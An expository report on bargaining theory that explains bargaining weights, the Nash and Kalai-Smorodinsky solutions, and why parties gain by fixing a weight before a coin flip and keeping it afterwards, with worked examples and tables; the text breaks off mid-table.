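# Fixing a bargaining weight before a coin flip and keeping it afterwards

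## What is a bargaining weight, and what does it mean to keep it?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements, such as a buyer and a seller or an employer and a union. A bargaining weight summarises which agreement two such parties reach. If U1 and U2 measure how well an agreement serves the first and the second party, the weight is the number μ in the sum U1 + μU2 that they jointly maximise. A larger μ goes with agreements that favour the second party more.

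When the parties do not yet know what they will be bargaining over, they can either fix the weight μ now and apply it to whatever turns up, or wait until they know and bargain then. If they fix it now, a weight that both accepted may later look like a poor deal to one of them. Economists, philosophers of rational choice and writers on LessWrong, an internet forum where decision theory is often discussed, have all worked on whether that party should keep to the weight anyway.

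### Utility has no natural zero or unit

The modern theory starts from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, and Nash starts from a Mr. Smith who may get a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose Smith can rank all such prospects, lotteries included, and his ranking is coherent: if he prefers A to B and B to C he prefers A to C, and he does not mind when someone swaps one prize in a lottery for another that he likes equally well. Then there is a function u that gives every prospect a number, with higher numbers for prospects he likes better, and with this property for lotteries:

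u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The number is Smith's utility. The right-hand side, an average weighted by probabilities, is his expected utility.

Suppose Smith's numbers are 0 for no car, 6 for the Buick and 10 for the Cadillac. This means he is indifferent between the Buick for certain and a 60% chance of the Cadillac. If we multiply each number by 5 and add 30, we get 30, 60 and 80. A 60% chance of 80 and a 40% chance of 30 average to 60, so he is still indifferent, and all his other choices stay the same. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Temperature scales have the same freedom, since Celsius and Fahrenheit are both correct even though they have different zero points and degree sizes.

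This freedom is harmless for one person, but with two people U1 + U2 has no meaning until somebody says how many units on one scale count for a unit on the other. Armstrong's LessWrong post *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell me* (2010) put this report's question in its present form, and a commenter there, Perplexed, compared the plain sum to adding apples to oranges. In that comparison, μ is a conversion factor, in apples per orange. If the second party doubles all its numbers, μ has to halve for the joint ranking to stay the same. Another commenter split μ into two factors, one that translates units and one for how much each party matters in the deal. That seems reasonable, though only their product affects which agreement ranks highest.

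### The bargaining problem and two solutions

We can plot every possible agreement as a point, with the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical. These points make up the feasible set. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties receive if they reach no agreement. Nash sets both of these utilities to zero, which fixes the zero of each party's utility scale but not its unit. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that either party can bring about disagreement alone, whereas an agreement needs both. For now, the theory also assumes that agreements are binding.

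The feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Lotteries guarantee this. If a couple can go to the park or to the cinema, they can also toss a coin to decide, and the toss gives each of them the average of their own utilities from the two outings.

An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making the other worse off. In the plot, such agreements lie along the upper right edge of the set, which is called the frontier. Most theorists assume that rational bargainers will end up somewhere on the frontier, but they disagree about where.

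Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from a different set of four axioms. It is the frontier point at which each party gets the same fraction of its own maximum gain. A party's maximum gain is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement.

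Kıbrıs gives an example in which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules choose different outcomes. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over t, the tariff between 0 and 1 that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail to agree, both get utility 0. The Union's utility is 1 − t. The candidate's is √t, which makes it risk-averse, so it prefers a middling tariff for certain to a gamble between the extremes. Nash's rule maximises (1 − t)√t, which gives t = 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. That gain is 1 for both, so their utilities must be equal, and solving 1 − t = √t gives a tariff of about 0.38, which is somewhat better for the candidate.

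Neither answer depends on the units of utility. Doubling the Union's utilities doubles the Nash product at every tariff, so the same tariff still maximizes it. Each side's utility as a fraction of its own maximum also stays the same. The tariff that maximizes the plain sum, however, can depend on the units. In a simpler version of the problem, where the Union's utility is 1 − t and the other side's is t, the sum is 1 at every tariff, so no tariff is better than another. Doubling the Union's utilities changes the sum to 2 − t, which is largest at a tariff of zero, the Union's best outcome. Setting μ to 2 corrects for the doubling.

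### Every efficient agreement has a weight

For any positive μ, the points at which U1 + μU2 equals a constant form a downward-sloping line. Raising the constant moves the line up and to the right. Any feasible point it touches last is Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one party and hurt neither would raise the sum further.

The converse is the more useful half, and it needs convexity. Take any Pareto-optimal point P. No feasible point lies in the quadrant above and to the right of P. The quadrant and the feasible set are both convex and do not overlap, so some straight line through P separates them. That line cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. So it slopes downwards, and every downward line has the form U1 + μU2 = constant for some positive μ. Since the whole feasible set lies on the near side of it, P maximises U1 + μU2. (In limiting cases the line is vertical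 or horizontal and only one party's utility counts, with μ at zero or infinity.)

The result fails without lotteries. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). No other option is better than (4, 4) for both parties, but no weight μ makes it the best choice, because μ must be at least 1.5 for (4, 4) to match (10, 0) and at most two thirds for it to match (0, 10). If the parties can toss a coin between the two extremes, each gets an expected 5, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient.

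In the tariff problem the frontier is a smooth curve, and each point between its ends has exactly one weight. With the Union as the first party, calculus gives μ as twice the candidate's utility at the chosen point.

| Rule | Tariff | Union's utility | Candidate's utility | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

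Choosing a point therefore means choosing a weight μ, even if the parties never mention it. For Nash's solution, the weight is always the first party's gain divided by the second's. Nash's proof uses this fact. He rescales both utilities so that the solution is at (1, 1), then shows that no feasible point has a sum above 2.

The match between points and weights is looser when the frontier has corners and straight edges. Nash's barter example has both. Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them and have no money. Under Nash's solution Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife, for gains of 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it should go to Jack only if μ, the weight on Jack's utility, is above 2. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so it should go to Bill only if μ is below 3. The other goods set no tighter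 limits, so every weight between 2 and 3 selects this same trade, which is a corner of the frontier. At exactly 3, the weighted sum is the same whether the knife goes to Bill, to Jack or to the winner of a lottery, and these outcomes form a straight edge. The parties need a further rule to choose among them, which is why Armstrong adds a tie-breaker to the definition of his solution.

### Plans made before the news

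So far we have taken the feasible set as known, but under uncertainty, whether someone is better off can depend on when we evaluate their welfare. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency that differ partly in the stage at which welfare is evaluated. *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies* (Hahn and Yannelis) bases its own definitions on the same three usual stages. The ex ante stage is before anyone has learned anything, the interim stage is after each party has learned its private information, and the ex post stage is after everything relevant is known. Two firms that plan to share an oil field are at the ex ante stage before any survey, at the interim stage when each has seen its own survey and kept it to itself, and at the ex post stage after they have drilled.

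The stage at which a choice is judged matters for a single person too. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Alice carries bulky raingear all day and doesn't need it. Ex post, she would have done better to leave it at home, but packing it may still have been the right decision given what she knew in the morning. Expected utility theory is the standard account of what makes a decision right in this second sense.

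Now suppose Alice gets a weather forecast. Packing the raingear is an action. A policy assigns an action to every piece of information that may arrive, for instance "pack if the forecast is wet, otherwise don't". Suppose wet and dry forecasts are equally likely, and rain follows a wet forecast 80% of the time and a dry one 10% of the time. Getting soaked is a loss of 10 for her, and carrying the gear is a loss of 3. Packing only on a wet forecast is the best policy ex ante, with an expected loss of 2, compared with 3 for always packing, 4.5 for never packing and 5.5 for packing only on a dry forecast.

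Then a wet forecast arrives. Alice updates by Bayes' rule, replacing her earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. Under these new probabilities, packing costs 3 and not packing has an expected cost of 8, so she packs, which matches her policy. Dynamic consistency means carrying out, at each later point, the plan one judged best at the start. Alice achieves it here without any effort of will.

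The reason is general. If news j has probability p_j and the policy answers it with action a_j, the policy's ex ante value is

Σ p_j × (expected utility of a_j, given j)

Each action appears in only one term, so the best policy consists of the best action for each term. When news j arrives, the agent faces that term without the factor p_j, and dropping a positive constant factor does not change which action is best. The argument assumes that Alice's tastes do not change and that what she would do on a wet day does not affect how she fares on a dry one. Updateless decision theory, under which agents follow the policy that was best by their prior probabilities, is most interesting when the second assumption fails.

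### What changes with two parties

Two parties who maximise U1 + μU2 with the same μ throughout are consistent in the same way as Alice. Their weighted sum works like one agent's utility function, so the plan that maximises it at the start also maximises it after any news. Keeping the weight means holding to that μ. As Perplexed puts it, the parties may adjust their tactics but not their notion of fairness. They can and should still use new information to work out which agreement now gives the highest sum.

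However, if they bargain again after the news, they may well agree on a different μ depending on what the news is. As a pair, they are then like an Alice whose tastes depend on the forecast, and the argument above no longer applies to them. This can happen even if each party is perfectly consistent individually.

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a choice facing two parties who want one AI to act for both. They can agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, with weights that will probably look wrong once they know the real shape of the frontier. Or they can give the AI the two functions separately and have it use a bargaining rule to compute the weights later, when more is known.

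Most of what follows uses a simpler example. A fair coin flip will determine which agreements are available to Ann and Ben. If it lands heads, they can choose an agreement worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, one worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ann, or any lottery between the two. If it lands tails, they can choose an agreement worth 1 to Ann and nothing to Ben, one worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ann, or any lottery between those. If they fail to agree, both get 0. In the plot, the heads frontier is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 1), and the tails frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 10).

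The numbers compare each person's prizes only with that person's other prizes. Ann's 10 and 1 mean that she is indifferent between a one-in-ten chance of her heads prize and her tails prize for certain. The weight μ determines whether her 10 outweighs Ben's 1. Both of them will see the coin, so there is no private information and no separate interim stage. Before the flip, their positions are symmetric. After heads, only Ann can enjoy the large prize, and Ben must either honour a weight fixed when he was just as likely to be the lucky one or ask for a new one.

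## Why do both parties lose if they wait for the coin before bargaining?

Suppose Ann and Ben wait for the coin, and it lands heads. They can hold a lottery in which Ann gets her prize with probability q and Ben gets his with probability 1 − q. Ann's expected utility is 10q and Ben's is 1 − q. Nash's rule maximises the product 10q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half, so Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 0.5. After tails, these payoffs are reversed. Before the flip, each expects the average of 5 and 0.5, which is 2.75. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leads to the same even lotteries, because they give each party half of its maximum gain.

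If they instead agree before the flip to maximise U1 + U2, they fix μ at 1. After heads, Ann's prize makes the sum 10 and Ben's makes it 1, so Ann gets hers for certain. After tails, Ben gets his. One of them ends up with 10 and the other with nothing, but before the flip each expects 5, which is 2.25 more than each expects if they wait to bargain.

### Armstrong's aircraft carrier

Armstrong's 2010 post has an example with the same structure. Two players can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. One of them also has a further option, in which that player gets an aircraft carrier and the other gets nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the lucky player about half a chance of the ship and the other player about half a chance of €3. (Armstrong rates Nash's rule somewhat higher, but with a prize this large the two rules nearly coincide.)

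Armstrong then supposes that both players know there will be a carrier but not who will get the offer. If they wait to find out before bargaining and then apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each starts with a one-in-four chance of a carrier, plus about one euro on average. If they agree beforehand that whoever gets the offer takes the carrier, each has a one-in-two chance of it. Anyone who values a carrier at much more than a few euros will prefer to agree beforehand.

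Armstrong claimed that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are inefficient in such situations if the parties apply them separately to whichever game comes up. He also claimed that every efficient way of handling the whole situation amounts to choosing one μ and maximising U1 + μU2 in every game that may arise. "Efficient" here means Pareto-optimal in the grand game, which is the whole uncertain situation treated as one bargaining problem in which the parties agree on a policy.

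Perplexed, who had a degree in economics, thought the claim about μ too familiar to need stating, since any bargaining solution amounts to a choice of μ. Perplexed found the demand for dynamic consistency distinctive, and read Armstrong as advising the parties to choose μ before the flip and keep it once they know how the coin landed. Armstrong replied that this demand follows from wanting a Pareto-optimal result in the grand game, and that he had not added it as a separate assumption.

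Perplexed also complained that the post included no calculations to support its claim of inefficiency. The complaint seems fair, and the coin example is simple enough to show where the loss comes from.

### The trade that Ann and Ben miss

If Ann and Ben wait for the coin, the ratio of their gains under Nash's rule implies a μ of 5/0.5 = 10 after heads and 0.5/5 = 0.1 after tails. The pair therefore gives Ben's utility 100 times as much weight after heads as after tails.

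Before the flip, they could improve on this with a swap. If the coin lands heads, Ben accepts 0.1 less than Nash's rule would give him, which moves the lottery from 50% to 60% in Ann's favour and gives her 1 more. If it lands tails, Ann accepts 0.1 less and Ben gets 1 more. Each of them now has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 0.1, an expected gain of 0.45. They can make the same swap four more times, until Ann is certain to win on heads and Ben on tails, and the five gains of 0.45 make up the missing 2.25. We can tell that both are better off without comparing Ann's utility with Ben's, because each weighs a possible gain against a possible loss on their own scale.

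Perplexed described the parties as trading commitments. Each commitment is like a lottery ticket because it depends on the coin. Ben commits to helping Ann if the coin lands heads, and in exchange Ann commits to helping Ben if it lands tails. Once both have seen the coin land heads, Ann's commitment is worthless to Ben, so he has no reason to accept it in exchange for his own.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules don't produce this improvement because neither depends on the units of utility. If we divide Ann's utilities after heads by ten and multiply Ben's by ten, we get the problem they face after tails. Both rules therefore treat the two problems alike and prescribe an even lottery each time, even though Ann likes her heads prize much better than her tails prize.

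If Ann and Ben apply Nash's rule once, before the flip, to the grand game, this information is available. The expected utilities they can reach have a corner at (5, 5), where the product is 25, higher than under any other policy. The problem in this example is therefore when the parties apply the rule. Perplexed similarly argued that Armstrong had found nothing wrong with the two rules themselves and had only shown that the best bargain depends on what the bargainers know. Whether Nash's rule is a good way to choose μ in general is a separate question.

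### One weight for every state

The coin example is an instance of a general result. Suppose the world can turn out in several ways, called states, and both parties give state j the same probability p_j. In each state they choose a point (a_j, b_j) from a convex feasible set, where a_j is the first party's utility and b_j the second's. A policy lists one such point for every state. Before the news, the first party expects Σ p_j a_j and the second expects Σ p_j b_j, and the weighted sum of these two is

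Σ p_j a_j + μ Σ p_j b_j = Σ p_j (a_j + μb_j)

The right-hand side has one term for each state, as in Alice's raingear problem.

If a policy maximises a_j + μb_j in every state j, with the same positive μ throughout, then it also maximises the total across states. Any policy that was better for one party and no worse for the other would have a larger total, which is impossible. The fixed-weight policy is therefore Pareto-optimal ex ante.

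For the converse, take any policy that is Pareto-optimal ex ante. The pairs of expected utilities in the grand game form a convex set, because they are averages of points from convex sets. The policy is an efficient point of that set, so it maximises the total for some μ. Suppose that in some possible state k the policy's point did not maximise a_k + μb_k. The parties could then switch to a better point in that state and leave the others unchanged. This would raise the total by p_k times the improvement, but the total is already at its maximum. So the policy's point maximises a_k + μb_k with the same μ in every state that can happen.

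Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* for any number of parties and finitely many states and actions. They show that a policy is ex ante efficient exactly when a single set of strictly positive weights makes it optimal in every state. To be efficient after the news, the policy only needs to be optimal in each state under some set of weights, which may differ between states.

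We can check the main policies open to Ann and Ben against this condition.

| Policy | Ann expects | Ben expects | μ that fits after heads | μ that fits after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger prize always wins | 5 | 5 | 10 or less | 0.1 or more |
| Ann always wins | 5.5 | 0 | 10 or less | 0.1 or less |
| Ben always wins | 0 | 5.5 | 10 or more | 0.1 or more |
| Even lottery both times | 2.75 | 2.75 | exactly 10 | exactly 0.1 |
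| The smaller prize always wins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 or more | 0.1 or less |

For the top three policies, which are efficient ex ante, some μ fits both columns, but no μ does for the bottom two. The last policy is very bad in expectation, yet once the coin has landed, no deal can help one party without hurting the other.

The theorem implies that if the later bargains fit no common weight, some fixed-weight policy is better for both Ann and Ben than waiting. This isn't true of every fixed-weight policy, since Ben would rather wait than accept the one on which Ann always wins.

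### Why differing weights leave something on the table

The swap between Ann and Ben also works in general. Suppose their agreement after heads fits only the weight μ, and their agreement after tails fits only a smaller weight ν. After heads, small changes to the agreement give Ann μ units of utility for each unit Ben gives up. After tails, Ann loses ν units for each unit Ben gains.

Suppose Ben gives up an expected amount e after heads and receives an expected amount d after tails, where both amounts already include the probabilities of heads and tails. Then Ben gains d − e and Ann gains μe − νd. Both gains are positive whenever d/e lies between 1 and μ/ν, and such a ratio always exists because μ is larger than ν. In the coin example, μ/ν is 100, and the swap above used a d/e of 10.

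Arieli and colleagues note that whether a policy is efficient ex ante does not depend on how likely the states are, as long as all of them are possible. If the coin lands heads 95% of the time, holding 50-50 lotteries after both outcomes is still wasteful. The odds do affect which weights both parties would prefer to waiting. With μ at 1, Ben would expect only 0.5, compared with about 0.73 from waiting. But with μ at 10, after heads the two prizes have equal weighted value, so the parties can give Ben a 30% chance of his prize then and his prize for certain after tails. Ann then expects 6.65 and Ben about 0.79, compared with 4.78 and 0.73 from waiting.

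The proof needs both parties to use the same probabilities, since otherwise we could not collect the terms state by state. When their beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum is not generally Pareto-optimal, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out.

Arieli and colleagues also derive a simple test from the common weight. A lottery between two deals is optimal only at a weight for which the deals tie. One lottery therefore determines μ, and a lottery in another state would require the same μ only by coincidence. For almost all payoffs, a policy can be efficient only if the number of actions it uses, added up over the states, is less than the number of parties plus the number of states. With two parties and a coin, the limit is three actions, while an even lottery between two deals after heads and another after tails use four.

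### Several games, and several agents

Armstrong extends the result to parties who know in advance which series of games they will play. The sum over states becomes a sum over games, and the same proof works. He requires the games to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect what the parties want from the next. Two games for €10 are independent if both parties' utilities are linear in such small amounts. Games for a left shoe and then the matching right shoe are not independent, because whoever wins the left shoe will value the right one more.

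Diffractor, who has written about bargaining on LessWrong, gives the example of a couple in which one partner cares a lot about the decorating and little about the food, while the other has the opposite priorities. If they bargain over each matter separately, they may compromise on both. If they bargain over the relationship as a whole, they agree on relative weights for their utilities and maximise the weighted sum in every decision, so each gets their way where they care most.

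Different agents acting in different places have the same problem. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents with different values who live in distant parts of a large universe and cannot interact, but who may still cooperate if they reason alike. If the utilities they produce add up, a Pareto-optimal result requires all of them to maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. The mathematics is nearly identical to that of the coin flip, with players in place of states.

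In one of Treutlein's examples, one agent has 10 units of a resource and another has 5. The richer agent's utility equals the total amount the two spend on its goal. The poorer agent's goal has diminishing returns. Wherever someone pursues it, producing x units of utility takes x²/2 units of the resource. If each agent spends everything on its own goal, the richer agent's utility is 10 and the poorer agent's is about 3.16.

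This is wasteful because the richer agent could produce a first unit of utility for the poorer one with only half a unit of resource, while the poorer agent uses more than three units of resource per unit of utility on the last bits it produces for itself. If each agent instead produces 1.8 units for the poorer agent's goal and uses the rest of its resources on the richer agent's, the utilities rise to 11.76 for the richer agent and 3.6 for the poorer one. At that point, both agents would need the same amount of resource to produce a little more utility for the poorer agent, and both are in effect maximising the same sum, the richer agent's utility plus 1.8 times the poorer agent's.

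### Curves, corners and ties

In the straight-line version of the coin example, a fixed weight gives everything to one party, and a reader might suspect that the result depends on this. It doesn't. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide things more finely, so that the heads frontier is the curve

x²/100 + y² = 1

where x is Ann's utility and y is Ben's. It runs from (10, 0) to (0, 1) as before but bulges outwards in between. The tails frontier is its mirror image. For a weight μ after heads, calculus puts the best point at

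x = 100/√(100 + μ²), y = μ/√(100 + μ²)

With μ fixed at 1, Ann gets 9.95 and Ben gets 0.10 after heads. These amounts are swapped after tails, so each expects 5.02 before the flip. If they wait and apply Nash's rule after the flip, Ann gets 7.07 and Ben gets 0.71 after heads. These amounts are also swapped after tails, so each expects only 3.89. They lose less by waiting than they do with straight lines, but each still loses more than a fifth of what they could have expected.

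We can also use the curve to see how much the parties lose from smaller changes in weight. In the next table, the party with the smaller prize gets a better weight after the flip, and we vary how much better.

| μ after heads | μ after tails | Each expects, straight lines | Each expects, curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.75 | 3.89 |

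(In the bottom row the prizes tie on the straight lines, and the 2.75 assumes that the parties then hold Nash's even lottery.)

In the thread under Armstrong's post, the commenter who split μ into two factors suggested that parties could bargain again each time over how much each of them matters. The reply was that every change in μ reduces utility. This is right on smooth frontiers, though small changes reduce it only slightly. Doubling μ after heads and halving it after tails loses Ann and Ben about half a percent of their utility.

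On straight lines the same change does no harm, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) are corners, like Bill and Jack's trade. The parties lose nothing as long as the range of weights for heads overlaps with the range for tails. Treutlein's proof that differing weights are inefficient likewise assumes smooth frontiers, and he expects slightly different weights to be harmless at a kink. So we should take Armstrong's claim that efficient parties use one μ to mean that one μ would account for everything they do, even if they never agreed on a number.

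Ties are a further exception. Suppose there is €10 to divide after heads and €10 after tails, and both parties' utilities are linear in money. Both frontiers then have the same slope. At the μ where one party's euro counts as much as the other's, every division gives the same weighted sum, so the parties can divide the money differently after heads and tails without lowering that sum. Waiting therefore does not leave both worse off. They still need a tie-breaker to choose a division, but it affects only how much each party gets.

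If Ben's weight is zero, the parties maximise Ann's utility alone, which can leave ties. For example, if Ann could have her full 10 after heads while Ben got anything up to 0.5, all of these deals would tie, including the one that pointlessly gives Ben nothing. But requiring μ to be positive would exclude the point (10, 0) at the end of the curve, which is Pareto-optimal. The curve is vertical there, so giving Ben a sliver of utility reduces Ann's by almost nothing, and any positive μ favours doing so.

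*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases by maximising in rounds. The parties first maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, in which some weights may be zero. They then maximise another weighted sum among the deals that tied, and repeat this until they use a sum in which every weight is positive. A deal is Pareto-optimal exactly when some finite sequence of this kind selects it. For Ann and Ben, this could mean maximising Ann's utility first and then giving Ben as much as possible without reducing hers.

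### Using the news without changing the terms

Ann and Ben can still respond to the coin when the weight is fixed. With μ at 1, they do opposite things after heads and after tails, and they would do worse otherwise. In Perplexed's terms, they change their tactics while keeping the same notion of fairness.

For example, suppose that after heads they discover that Ben's prize is worth 12 to him, instead of the 1 they expected. With μ at 1, the prize now goes to Ben, and Ann cannot object that the coin favoured her. But if his prize is worth 1 after all, Ben cannot ask for a μ of 10 on the ground that he was unlucky. He also cannot multiply all his utilities by 20 after the flip, which would make his prize count for 20 against Ann's 10. Armstrong remarks that it would be foolish to agree on μ and then let the players rescale their utilities, so they must also keep the scales they used when they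 set μ.

When the frontiers are straight lines, parties who wait for the coin learn who has the large prize, then revise the weight by just enough to make that information irrelevant. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, they hold an even lottery, as they would have if they had agreed on one beforehand and never looked at the coin. Perplexed asked why the parties should not revise their notion of fairness as well, but there is no dispute that doing so leaves both worse off in expectation before the flip.

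### How the later bargain can be Pareto-optimal too

Perplexed was puzzled that Armstrong called the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions inefficient, since both rules pick a Pareto-optimal point by definition in a two-party problem. But Armstrong was judging the solutions by the parties' beliefs before the flip.

After heads, Ann and Ben both give tails a probability of zero. None of the deals they can still make improves on (5, 0.5) for one of them without hurting the other, so that bargain is Pareto-optimal by their current beliefs. Before the flip, they gave tails a probability of one half. By those beliefs, Ann's promise to concede after tails gained Ben 0.5 in expectation, and his own promise lost him only 0.05. The swap helped both of them before the flip, but after heads Ben would lose 0.1 by it and gain nothing.

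So a bargain is Pareto-optimal only relative to some set of beliefs. Perplexed said that treating Pareto-optimality as an objective property of the bargain would be the "mind projection fallacy", a LessWrong term for mistaking a fact about what someone knows for a fact about the thing itself. Perplexed first summed this up by saying that what you know can hurt you, then corrected it to say that what the other party knows can hurt you. The correction fits the coin example, where Ann loses the swap after heads because Ben has seen the coin. If he had not seen it, and did not suspect that Ann had, he would still agree to the swap.

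Arieli and colleagues observe that a policy that is efficient ex ante is also efficient ex post in every state, but a policy that is efficient ex post in every state may not be efficient ex ante. After heads, the deal that gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing is Pareto-optimal, and so is the even lottery. A new bargain would treat Ben better, but only by giving Ann less.

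## How should the weight be chosen before the flip?

A constant weight is efficient, but Ann and Ben still have to choose which constant to use. With a fair coin the choice is easy, because their positions mirror each other, which suggests a μ of 1. The choice is harder if heads has a probability of 95%, because Ann is then very likely to be the lucky one and both of them know it.

At these odds, Ben would rather wait than accept a μ of 1. That weight gives Ann an expected utility of 9.5 and Ben 0.5, while waiting and then holding Nash's even lotteries gives Ann 4.775 and Ben 0.725.

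### Bargaining once, over the whole flip

The obvious approach is to apply a bargaining solution to the grand game and read the weight off the result. The frontier of the grand game has two straight stretches. One runs from (9.55, 0), where Ann always wins, to (9.5, 0.5), where the larger prize wins. The other runs from there to (0, 1.45), where Ben always wins. On this longer stretch Ben gets his prize for certain after tails, and the two hold some lottery after heads. Each unit that Ben gains there costs Ann 10, so every deal on it satisfies

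(Ann's utility) + 10 × (Ben's utility) = 14.5

All that remains to settle is Ann's chance in the heads lottery.

Suppose first that both get 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's rule maximises the product of their utilities. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so Ann's utility and ten times Ben's are both 7.25. Ann therefore gets 7.25 and Ben gets 0.725.

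Now suppose that if Ann and Ben fail to agree before the flip, they bargain after it. Ann then starts from a utility of 4.775 and Ben from 0.725. Multiplying Ben's utility by ten gives 7.25, so the two starting points add up to 12.025 of the 14.5. Nash's rule splits the remaining 2.475 equally, which gives (6.01, 0.85).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Ann and Ben the same fraction f of the most each could get. With no deal valued at 0, Ann could get at most 9.55 and Ben at most 1.45, so 9.55f + 14.5f = 14.5. Then f is about 0.60, and Ann gets 5.76 and Ben gets 0.87.

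| How they decide | Ann expects | Ben expects | Ann's chance after heads | μ on the curved frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 1 |
| Wait, then Nash | 4.78 | 0.73 | 50% | 10 or 0.1 |
| Nash, no deal means 0 | 7.25 | 0.73 | 76% | 7.3 |
| Nash, no deal means waiting | 6.01 | 0.85 | 63% | 8.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, no deal means 0 | 5.76 | 0.87 | 61% | 8.3 |

When the frontiers are straight lines, the last three rows all have a μ of exactly 10 and differ only in the tie-breaker. The final column therefore uses the curved frontiers from the previous section, where each of these agreements has its own weight.

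### What happens if they fail to agree

Ben's share under Nash's rule depends on what "no deal" means. If it means a payoff of 0, he gets exactly what he would have got by waiting, and Ann takes the whole gain from agreeing early. If it means waiting, they share the gain.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the disagreement point rules out any agreement that leaves someone worse off than having no agreement, and that it strengthens the position of a party who stands to gain little from agreeing. At ten to one, waiting is worth 7.25 to Ben and 4.775 to Ann, so Ben has less to lose if the talks fail.

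The parties in the paper are moral theories that one person finds partly plausible. Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and someone has to choose the disagreement point. One candidate is the "anti-utopia point", which gives each party the lowest utility it gets anywhere on the frontier. Another is the "random dictator" point, where a lottery picks one party to get its favourite option. In the coin example, the anti-utopia point is (0, 0). The random dictator point, with even odds, is half of 9.55 and half of 1.45, which is what Ann and Ben expect from waiting.

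For Ann and Ben, the disagreement point should reflect what would happen without a deal before the flip. If they can still talk afterwards, Ben can decline an early deal and wait, so waiting seems the right disagreement point. Using 0 instead can produce an agreement that one party would refuse. Suppose the coin is fair, and after heads there is one prize, worth 2 to whoever gets it. After tails there is only one possible deal, worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If they wait, they decide who gets the heads prize by a second fair toss, so Ann expects 1.5 and Ben 1. Nash's rule, applied before the flip with a disagreement point of 0 for each, gives Ben the heads prize three times out of four to make up for Ann's better deal after tails. Each then expects 1.25, so Ann would rather wait.

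Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, constructed a rule that avoids this. Parties who follow it always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. In the example above, any such rule has to choose (1.5, 1), because any outcome better for one party would give the other less than waiting offers. The rule does not extend easily to more than two parties. According to *Extension of the Perles-Maschler solution to N-person bargaining games* (1994), Perles showed that the rule's axioms are already incompatible for three.

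### Putting both utilities on one scale

The parties can instead work out the weight directly by normalising their utilities, which means rescaling both by some common standard, and then maximising the plain sum. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the relative utilitarian solution, which sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at its best outcome. Peitler also reports that Baris, adapting a theorem of Myerson's, derived this solution from a kind of dynamic consistency. This requires that when an arbitrator plans an outcome for each bargaining problem that might arise, the expected result is the solution to the expected problem.

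Ann and Ben would have to normalise once, for the grand game. If they normalised separately after each flip, the scales would make μ equal to 10 after heads and 0.1 after tails, so the weight would again depend on the coin.

Normalising once, with no deal at 0, gives a μ of 9.55/1.45, or about 6.6. This weight always selects the larger prize, so Ben gets 0.5, which he would refuse. Any other μ between 0.1 and 10 gives the same deal, and any μ above 10 gives Ben both prizes, which Ann would refuse. Only a μ of exactly 10 allows a deal that both prefer to waiting, but it also produces a tie that normalisation cannot break.

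More weights work when the frontier is curved, and any weight between about 6.6 and 9.9 leaves both people better off than waiting. The relative utilitarian weight falls just outside this range, giving Ben 1.022, when waiting would give him 1.025.

Treutlein objects to normalisation on these grounds. A compromise should give everyone a positive expected gain, or rational parties won't join it, and a common scale does not guarantee that. His target is variance normalisation, which stretches or shrinks the utility functions until all have the same spread. He gives an example with two players who each choose between two actions:

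| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish | Other | −3 | −1 |
| Helpful | Selfish | −1 | 3 |
| Helpful | Other | −4 | 2 |

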